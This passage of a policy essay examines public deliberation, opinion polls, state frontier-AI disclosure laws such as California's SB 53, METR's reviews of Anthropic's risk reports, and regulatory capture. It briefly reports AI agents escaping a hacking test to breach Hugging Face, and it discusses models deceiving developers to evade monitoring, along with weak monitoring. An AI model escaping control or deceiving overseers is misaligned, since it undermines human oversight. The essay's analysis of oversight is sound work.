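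She discusses an obvious weakness of the quick version, which is that the companies would own the systems that summarise what people say about them. She cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or individualist than any of the countries surveyed.

### Representation, transparency and accountability

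Austin argues that any system for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. The exercises so far have been more representative and transparent than accountable.

Representation is still far from perfect. People who accept an invitation to spend three weekends on AI probably differ from those who throw the letter away. Even a purely random group of only 29 people would have about a 23% chance of including nobody from a minority that makes up 5% of the population (0.95^29 ≈ 0.23). Organisers can correct for age or income, but not for every opinion or experience. The online exercises left out people who knew nothing of generative AI or could not read English, though a model's failures may hurt them too.

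Supporters reply that the realistic alternative is usually less representative. A facilitator in Snohomish County told KNKX that public meetings attract older, retired homeowners. Landemore adds that the first democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. Her example shows that a flawed start can be fixed later, but the people left out had to wait a long time.

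Anthropic and OpenAI both released their participants' data, so outsiders can check the analysis. Briefing materials are harder to check, because an accurate text can still steer readers by what it omits. Stanford had academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, vet the materials for its forum on agents. Organisers could go further by letting participants call their own witnesses. In Snohomish County, several members wanted to question county staff, but the county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, so members heard nothing directly from the people who would have to follow their advice.

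Control of the agenda is a more serious problem than the briefings. Companies have asked the public how a chatbot should answer and what an agent should do without permission, which is useful for designing a product, but not what chance of disaster would justify halting a training run. Even in Snohomish County, an assembly member complained that facilitators dismissed concerns about data centres as off topic. She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, which the facilitators agreed to attach to the final report as an appendix. Every assembly could reserve time for questions that its members choose.

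Accountability is the weakest point, because sponsors can ignore the results. Snohomish County's council members promised to consider the recommendations they received in July, but not to adopt them. An elected council can defend this because voters can punish it for ignoring good advice. A company can't use the same defence. When OpenAI rejects a proposal, the people it consulted have no vote and no way to appeal. For this reason, *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that the public needs ways to contest what companies decide.

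Past examples suggest that a citizens' assembly's influence depends heavily on its sponsor's commitment. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly recommended in 2017 that the country end its constitutional ban on abortion, and the government held a referendum in which about two thirds of voters agreed. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter", but his government later dropped or weakened many of them. An AI company could promise to answer every recommendation by a fixed date and publish its reasons for each refusal. It could also let an independent body choose the questions, which would be inexpensive but would mean giving up a good deal of control.

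## Does wider public understanding change policy?

A citizens' assembly informs a few dozen people and then relies on its sponsor to act. Some campaigners and educators hope that governments would regulate frontier AI better if millions of people understood it better. The case for putting safety choices to ordinary citizens depends heavily on this hope, because public judgement matters little if it never affects a law. Campaign groups depend on it too, since much of their power over legislators comes from the voters they can mobilise. Governments that claim authority because voters can remove them need voters who notice how they handle AI. Developers need it least, because if public pressure rarely produces law, the self-regulation they describe as interim could last for years.

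Understanding might reach policy by five routes:

- Attention: people who grasp a danger talk about it, and legislators notice.
- Informed preferences: people who know more want different rules, and officials find out what they want.
- Votes: candidates who ignore the issue lose.
- Compliance: people follow rules and take precautions more readily when they see the point of them.
- Reports of failure: users recognise that a system has gone wrong and tell somebody who can act.

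These routes need different kinds of knowledge. A legislator may respond to alarmed voters who know very little, but people need to be able to recognize a failure to report it usefully.

### The deficit model

The deficit model is the view that people resist a technology mainly because they don't understand it, so information would bring them closer to expert opinion. People on opposite sides of debates about AI make this assumption. Enthusiasts may think the public is afraid because it is ignorant, while campaigners may think the public is calm for the same reason.

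Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, tested how closely people's knowledge of science is related to their attitudes towards it. They gathered 193 national surveys, carried out in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004, that asked people factual questions about science and their opinions of it. They estimated the link between the two in each survey, controlling for age, sex and education, and then pooled the 499 estimates.

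The average correlation between quiz scores and attitudes to science was 0.08. Someone who scored one standard deviation above the average on the quiz would be only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable to science. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that is the difference between the 50th percentile and the 53rd. The correlation is weak but appears almost everywhere. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues later found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries (*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, 2024).

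The link between knowledge and attitudes varied by subject. For general knowledge of science, it was 0.14 with attitudes to science as a whole but close to zero with attitudes to genetically modified food. Knowledge of biology and genetics predicted attitudes to that food better, at about 0.07 (the sum of the model's coefficients). Teaching general science would therefore be a poor way to change opinions about a particular technology, though teaching people about the technology itself might do slightly more.

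None of these figures shows that knowledge causes approval, since people who already like science may learn more about it. Knowledge can also strengthen opinions in both directions. Allum and colleagues cite a 1992 British study in which well-informed people held both very positive and very negative views of agricultural biotechnology. This gives reason to doubt that AI education would produce either support for the industry or support for strict regulation.

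### What the polls on AI rules measure

For Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers telephoned 1,397 American adults in March and asked whether they thought "the government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not". Seventy-four percent said no, 13% said yes, and the rest gave no opinion. Polls from the autumn found similar views. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% supported more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% supported less. In October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% held that view.

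Majorities of this size are good evidence that Americans are dissatisfied, but not that they understand frontier AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI. The regulation question also covered every "use of AI", including hiring software, chatbots in schools and fake political advertisements. Someone who wanted a limit on training powerful models and someone who wanted labels on doctored videos could both answer no.

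The Quinnipiac results do give some idea of how opinion varies with knowledge, or at least with the knowledge people say they have.

| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Share of adults | Very concerned about AI | Very or somewhat excited about AI | Don't know enough to say whether those leading AI represent their interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 14% | 50% | 44% | 27% |
| A good amount | 31% | 39% | 44% | 36% |
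| Just some | 34% | 35% | 37% | 50% |
| Hardly anything | 19% | 31% | 12% | 69% |

People who said they knew a great deal were more likely to be very concerned than people who said they knew hardly anything, and also far more likely to be excited. That resembles the older finding on biotechnology. The top row covers only about 200 people, so each of its figures could be off by roughly nine points, and the young were much more likely than the old to say they knew a great deal. Still, the pattern conflicts with both versions of the deficit model, which would predict that concern and excitement move in opposite directions as knowledge rises.

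Support for regulation also leaves open who should do it. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. According to Navigator Research, the public most trusts independent experts outside government and the industry. This seems a sensible preference for somebody who knows little about AI, because a person can want independent oversight without understanding the technology.

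Most poll questions also let people support every goal without choosing between them. In polling described by Ortutay and Sanders, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, which is President Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown. A legislator can learn more from that ranking than from the headline figure, though respondents didn't have to say how much economic growth they would give up for more safety.

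Polls by campaign groups should be read with extra care. *New Polling*, from the AI Policy Institute, which presses for oversight of catastrophic risks, reported that 81% of voters in states with close Senate races preferred "regulatory guardrails" and 6% preferred no regulation. Few people object to guardrails in the abstract, but a law has to specify a test and a penalty, and some of the 81% would probably withdraw their support once they saw those details.

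### Asking people after they have heard the arguments

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland developed a survey method it calls a policymaking simulation. Respondents read a short briefing on a proposal and rate arguments for and against it before deciding whether to support it. The purpose is to learn what people would want if they had heard the debate that legislators hear.

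The briefing can influence respondents' answers. In its August 2025 AI questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents that some AI programs had broken regulations without being instructed to, given incorrect information, made flawed decisions or treated groups unfairly. These points are all true and relevant, but they are also reasons to regulate, so the result depends on how good the opposing arguments are.

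The AI questions in the 2026 survey were much closer to an ordinary poll. The questions, reproduced in the Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence*, give a sentence or two of explanation and then ask people whether they favour or oppose each proposal, with no arguments to rate first. The national survey reached 2,509 people in February through online panels that anybody can join. Its results still differ from Quinnipiac's.

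| Question | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University: government not doing enough to regulate the use of AI | 74% | 59% | 88% |
| Navigator Research: want more regulation of AI | 66% | 61% | 74% |
| Program for Public Consultation: new AI programs that make important decisions about people must pass a government-designed test | 78% | 78% | 82% |
| Program for Public Consultation: government may audit such programs already in use | 74% | 73% | 77% |
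| Program for Public Consultation: create a federal agency for AI | 80% | 79% | 85% |
| Program for Public Consultation: work towards a treaty to regulate large-scale AI | 77% | 78% | 82% |

The parties differ by 29 points on Quinnipiac's question and by four to six on Maryland's. A likely reason is that Quinnipiac asked people to rate the performance of a government led by a Republican president, while Maryland asked about proposals and explained their purpose. Learning can't explain the difference, because Maryland's respondents had learned almost nothing. Maryland's question format also left at most 2% undecided, against 13% in the Quinnipiac poll, so some people with no real opinion probably picked "favor" because it sounded reasonable.

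To measure what the arguments add, researchers would have to give them to one of two randomly assigned groups, then ask both groups the same question. Randomised experiments on AI are scarce and tend to measure worry more than policy views. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to 10,800 people across three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about harms that AI already causes. A short message can therefore draw attention to a risk, but people who are worried do not necessarily support a particular law.

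Climate research shows that people can learn more about a problem without becoming more supportive of public action on it. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues published an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, some of whom read that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message corrected people's estimates of that agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, a substantial effect. Support for public action rose by 0.02 standard deviations, too small a change to distinguish from zero.

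AI may be different, because most people made up their minds about the climate long ago, while many have yet to do so about frontier models. Watching a model break into a computer network might also persuade people more than reading a sentence about it. But present evidence suggests that people will remember the facts from a public information campaign and mostly keep their views on policy.

### When AI decides votes

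The midterm elections of November 2026 gave voters a chance to act on their opinions. Candidates could easily have known those opinions, because the Maryland programme had published surveys from 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts in July, according to Opinion Today (2026).

Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the factors driving people's votes, at 1%. Yet Mills also reports that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres.

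The difference lies mainly in what people were voting on. Someone choosing a senator has to weigh AI against inflation, abortion and other issues, and AI is seldom the deciding one. In a local measure, voters decide a single question about a building they can picture. Of the people who told Quinnipiac they opposed a data centre in their community, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. These voters did not need to know how models work, and their victories did not make any model safer, except perhaps by slowing the growth of computing power.

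Despite Buchanan's 1%, politicians could still lose votes by ignoring AI. The same respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, and a minor issue can decide a close race. But a party leader who blocks an AI bill probably knows that doing so risks very few votes.

### Users who take precautions and users who report

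Widespread compliance matters less for frontier AI than for vaccination or recycling, because most of the proposed duties fall on a few companies. It matters more for cyber defence, where the NCSC's advice to install security updates within hours works only if thousands of organisations understand why they should hurry. But knowing about a risk may not be enough to change habits. Half of the adults in the Quinnipiac poll had used AI for research, while only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time.

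User reports require fewer people, and the events of 2026 offer better evidence that they are useful. The German wiki episode became public only after the Nightingale researchers used a little specialist knowledge to recognise what the agents were doing. California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel through which developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. Few people can use it unless they know it exists and can recognise an incident.

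### What officials do with public comments

Governments also invite people to say what rules they want. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three such consultations, looking at who responded, what background material the government supplied, how widely it advertised, and whether it showed that it had used the answers.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
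| Subject | Responsible AI | Roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | Models with openly available weights |
| Responses | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Roughly one response for every | 52,000 people | 700,000 people | 1 million people |
| Who responded | 36% of published responses came from individuals and 24% from firms | 58% came from academics and 1% from people listed simply as individuals | 74% came from individuals and 9% from firms |

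All three governments supplied background material, but none advertised widely or did enough to help people without expertise respond. Australia made the most effort, and also held roundtables and an online town hall, which together drew about as many people as the written consultation. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that officials in all three countries were unresponsive even to the few people who took part, and that much of what citizens said was not reflected in policy.

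The low numbers are less damning than they look, because officials should judge a comment by its argument, and one engineer's comment pointing out a loophole may be more useful than a thousand form letters. It is also hard to prove that officials ignored someone. In the American case, anonymous commenters strongly supported open models, and the agency's July 2024 report advised against restricting these models for the time being. The comments may have influenced that advice, or the agency may have reached it independently. Unless officials explain which arguments changed the draft, people who comment can't find out whether they made a difference, and will be less inclined to comment again.

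### Parties, party leaders and the autumn of 2026

Wider attention can make an issue harder to legislate on if the parties begin to compete over it. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines how this happens, using a survey of American state legislators and case studies of laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois enacted between 2019 and 2022. It identifies four things that can turn a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue becomes part of.

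The last of these lets supporters of a bill on algorithms present it as a matter of insurance pricing, for example, and keep it away from policing, where the parties already have fixed positions. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". It worked fairly well in the early years, when AI was not associated with either party and legislators deferred to academics whom both sides trusted. Agreement became rarer as lobbying grew more coordinated and proposals moved from study groups to firm regulation.

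The survey is only modest evidence for this account. Researchers emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices answered, or about 2%. The sample resembled state legislators in general, with slightly more Republicans, but those who replied may have been unusually interested in AI. They answered a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few voters had an opinion on the subject. The case studies covered only bills that passed, so they provide little evidence about why others failed.

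September 2026 tested whether the two parties could still cooperate under public pressure, and up to a point they could. Soon after news of the wiki incident broke, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risk from their companies' products. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, counts several joint efforts within about a week:

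- Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, a Republican and a Democrat, demanded a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems.
- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had a bill to require a "kill switch" that a human could activate.
- Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte promoted a broader regulatory bill, the Frontier Act.

Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that the recent incidents "have removed lingering doubts" about the damage that AI agents could do. They cited the incidents rather than a poll, which suggests that reports of failure can influence legislators without first changing public opinion. Some of this bipartisan work predated the alarm, but the alarm added urgency and the hope of a vote.

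The vote did not take place. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ended after the election, and said Congress should "not smother American innovation". Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Most bills in the Senate need 60 votes out of 100, so supporters had to agree among themselves before they could hope to win over anyone else. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that they had not agreed. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, but Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the outcome would let the industry police itself.

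Public opinion did not get the bills passed. In early October, a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough and wanted new regulations. By early December, Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI safety. Public alarm may have contributed to the White House Accord, but the Accord is voluntary.

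Public opinion has had more success in blocking measures. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have limited states' power to regulate AI. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* notes that the vote matched majority opinion. But 17 Republican governors and many state attorneys general and legislators also opposed the provision because they wanted to keep their own powers, so the vote is weak evidence that the public made the difference. Opponents also had an easier task, since they only had to remove a paragraph from a bill that leaders badly wanted to pass.

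Attention and reports of failure therefore have the best support of the five routes, because they led members of both parties to demand a law in September. The evidence that better information changes what people want is much weaker, and such a change would matter less anyway, since most Americans already want more regulation than they have. The harder step is turning that demand into federal law. Few people choose a member of Congress because of AI, so the leaders who control the timetable lose little by waiting. California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier models while Congress did not, although their voters had no special knowledge of AI, because the legislators who wrote those bills could get them to a vote.

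## Do published reports tell outsiders enough?

The laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish what they do about risk. Legislators, journalists and researchers must therefore judge the risk largely from the developers' own documents. In 2026 METR compared one developer's public risk report with the private version, and the differences affected METR's judgement.

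### Trust but verify

Bommasani and colleagues named California's approach "trust but verify". Developers know their models best, so the state lets them choose their own safeguards. In return, they must disclose the evidence behind those safeguards, and the state keeps some way to check it. The California report cites consumer products and energy as industries where regulators could build on companies' expertise because they could also verify the companies' safety claims. For AI, it also recommends protecting whistleblowers and creating "safe harbors" that would shield outside researchers from legal action for testing a model.

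*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should carry this out. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports, so the assessment comes partly from someone who helped design the approach. The report defends SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma and calls it a first step. It recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

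SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on checking their claims. It gives no official the power to test a model, and it has no safe harbour for outside researchers. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version would have required developers to undergo annual third-party audits from 2030, leaving time for an auditing industry to grow. The final law instead requires developers only to describe how they use third parties.

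### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the statute, which covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

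The law deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Discrimination by hiring software, which civil society groups put first at Bletchley, is outside this definition.

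| What developers must provide | Who must provide it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework, reviewed every year, with reasons for any material change within 30 days | Large developers | The public |
| A report with each new model, giving its release date, intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | The public |
| In the same report, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part third parties played | Large developers | The public |
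| A summary of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| A report of any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovery | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services |
| A warning within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police |

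California's public records law does not apply to the incident reports or the summaries on internal use. Officials may pass incident reports to the Legislature, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send it an annual summary with the names removed. An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments for internal models public, but a late change moved them to this confidential channel, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. That was a serious loss for the public, because the model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was an internal one.

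It is also doubtful whether the law required OpenAI to report that breach. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the breach caused none of them. The remaining kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they escaped, so lawyers could argue about nearly every part of that definition. If the breach qualified, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after its staff made the link to Hugging Face. The public could not have checked whether OpenAI had reported it.

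The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, cut from $10 million during the same late changes. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large. Smaller frontier developers have duties under the law but face no civil penalty for breaking them. Only the state's Attorney General can sue.

### Protection for employees

Whistleblowers are the authorities' best chance of learning what a developer has left out of its reports. SB 53 protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law itself, and they need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. Outside the company, they can go to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

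An employee who sues over retaliation must show that speaking up probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same even if the employee had not spoken up. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, and a judge can order relief before the case ends. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

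The protection has gaps besides the exclusion of journalists and campaign groups. The late changes removed contractors, who do much of the industry's testing and data work. The protection also does not cover reports to independent evaluators such as METR, so an OpenAI engineer who took a worry about monitoring to METR would have to rely on some other law.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Two other large states have since used it as a model.

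| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed it | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and has already opened registration for the companies covered. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The shorter deadline would help most in a case like Hugging Face, where an early warning might have let other companies check their own systems for the same agents.

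Illinois has gone furthest on verification by becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can ask for records that readers of the published framework don't see. How much the public gains will depend on how freely auditors can report, which nobody will know before 2028.

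### What the first year produced

SB 53 has produced frameworks, including Anthropic's new "frontier compliance framework", which accompanies its older and more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that the new document contains no binding provisions on the internal use of models, one of several criticisms summarised in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Dario Amodei answered that the company needed the flexibility.

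In February 2026 the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, Fortune reported. OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model "High" for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's safety framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also act on their own for long periods. The Midas Project could make this accusation only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the rating, but the group could not take the company to court. The Attorney General seems not to have brought a public case under the law so far.

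The public has learned nothing from incident reports yet, because the first summary is not due until next year. All that people outside government know about the incidents of 2026 came from other sources.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics score developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, provides a useful baseline for measuring the law's effect. The 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, came out in December, weeks before SB 53 took effect. The average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and the big American frontier developers were in the middle. Some of the fall may reflect new companies and tougher questions rather than growing secrecy. The researchers found that companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.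 SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish any of this, so every company could comply fully and still score badly.

### What METR saw behind the documents

Anthropic publishes far more about its risks than the summaries SB 53 requires, so its reports should tell outsiders enough if any published reports can. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than 60 pages to misalignment alone, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer never intended. The argument rests on eight numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and a critic can challenge each one separately.

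An expert can spot weak evidence in a company's report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research since its release.

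METR read the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on that document. Their best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

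The reason for the rating matters even though the rating itself did not change. If the risk is low because the models are limited, it will rise as they improve, but if monitoring is keeping it low, it may stay low for longer. A legislator who read only the public report could easily have concluded that monitoring was the reason, and put off a law that the other explanation would have made urgent.

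The private version also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

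The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would have thought Anthropic was further than it was from the early warning threshold that its safety policy sets for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already, though METR still agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

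### An estimate without most of its evidence

METR published a fuller study of the acceleration on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models themselves. They compared the current pace with that from March 2024 to October 2025, partly with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

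| What METR estimated or collected | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement about well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
| Anthropic's models on the benchmark index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Staff's own sense of how much faster they work with AI | About 12 |

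The staff figure comes from informal polls on the company's chat system. It measures something different from the other rows, because an engineer who writes code twelve times faster may still wait weeks for a training run to finish. METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

These figures show outsiders that the benchmarks alone are consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. Outsiders would need the rest of the evidence to understand why METR settled on a factor of two, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The public therefore got a better-informed opinion than it could have formed from Anthropic's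 documents, but could not check it.

### How much secrecy is justified

Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His defence has some force even for people who care only about safety, because publishing methods for faster research would speed up a race that many of them want to slow. But the same details are also evidence of how fast risk is growing, and the company that decides what to hide has a commercial interest in hiding it.

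Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, makes a strong argument on the other side in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules even if the public never sees the books. No such rules exist for loss of control, and Cotra argues that nobody can develop them while the evidence stays hidden and everyone has to trust somebody's private judgement. She wrote this in a personal capacity, six weeks before METR's study appeared with most of its key evidence missing.

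Cotra is probably right about evidence that safeguards work. How often a monitor misses a planted attack is seldom a valuable trade secret, though publishing the exact method of evading the monitor may be dangerous. Evidence about the speed of research is harder to separate from the methods behind it, and METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. A state office could receive that material in confidence. California already has a channel for this, since developers send its Office of Emergency Services summaries on internal use. Michael Chen, one of the Carnegie report's writers, now works there. But the office gets only summaries, and it would need many more specialists to question them.

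Redaction does less harm when readers know which conclusions it affects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR could state that the companies had hidden nothing important to its conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. SB 53 requires developers to describe and justify their redactions, as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the full text for five years. It does not require them to disclose whether the hidden material would weaken their conclusions, though they could do this without revealing any secrets.

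### Promises with no minimum standard

SB 53 penalises a developer that breaks its own safety framework but sets no minimum for what the framework must promise. This gives a cautious company lawyer good reason to write a vague one. The audits that California dropped would not have fixed this. They would only have checked whether a company followed its own protocols, so a company that promised little would have passed.

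Supporters can reply that even a vague framework is public, so customers, journalists and legislators can compare it with a competitor's. The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, in the framework or elsewhere. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The statement "Not yet by a factor of 2" would almost certainly be exempt.

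Amodei has said that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. Ziosi and colleagues expect further laws to build on it. These are fair defences of the law as a first step, but a state that wants developers to be safe as well as candid will have to set some standards itself.

### Who can use the documents

Few people will read a risk report this long, but one reader can find something in it that matters to everybody. Most coverage of Anthropic's August report led with its rating for misalignment, which the company had raised from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported a disclosure from much further in: for eleven months, filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on those contractor chats. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlighted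 other admissions, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Journalists can find in a report only what the company chose to include, so the most forthcoming developer risks the worst headlines. A law requiring all developers to disclose the same facts would spread that risk more fairly.

Researchers can test whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion, as METR did with the staff survey, but they can rarely tell what is missing from a document. In METR's case, the most useful corrections came from figures and examples in the private report.

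From published reports, legislators can learn which precautions several companies already take, and make those legal minimums. They can also see which questions the companies avoid. State disclosure laws give them far more information than the federal testing framework, which the White House has not released. From January they will have the first annual summary of incidents in California, but it will omit the companies' names, so they will struggle to tell whether the incidents reflect one careless developer or an industry-wide problem.

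Publication gives courts something specific to hold a company to. California's Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its own framework, and can seek the unredacted documents for as long as the company must keep them. Members of the public have no right to sue under SB 53, but someone harmed by a model could use a published risk assessment in an ordinary negligence case as evidence that the developer knew of the danger. Investors have a stronger position. Anthropic announced in a filing for a sale of shares that it had met its research threshold, and a seriously misleading statement there could cost it far more than $1 million.

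## Does closer access to developers inform outsiders or capture them?

METR could correct Anthropic's public account of its risks only because Anthropic let METR read its private account. Outsiders need this kind of access to learn what published reports leave out, but a developer that grants it gains a chance to influence the people who check its work. Capture occurs when the people meant to oversee an industry come to serve its interests or share its outlook. The economist George Stigler made the classic argument in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

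Overseers can depend on an industry for money, jobs or information. An evaluator funded by one developer's fees has a reason to keep that developer happy, and so does an official who hopes to work there next year. A senator who hears about AI only from the companies may sincerely adopt their view of which risks matter, even with nothing to gain financially. Banning gifts would not change what that senator hears, and a second source of information would do little to reduce the official's incentive to please a future employer.

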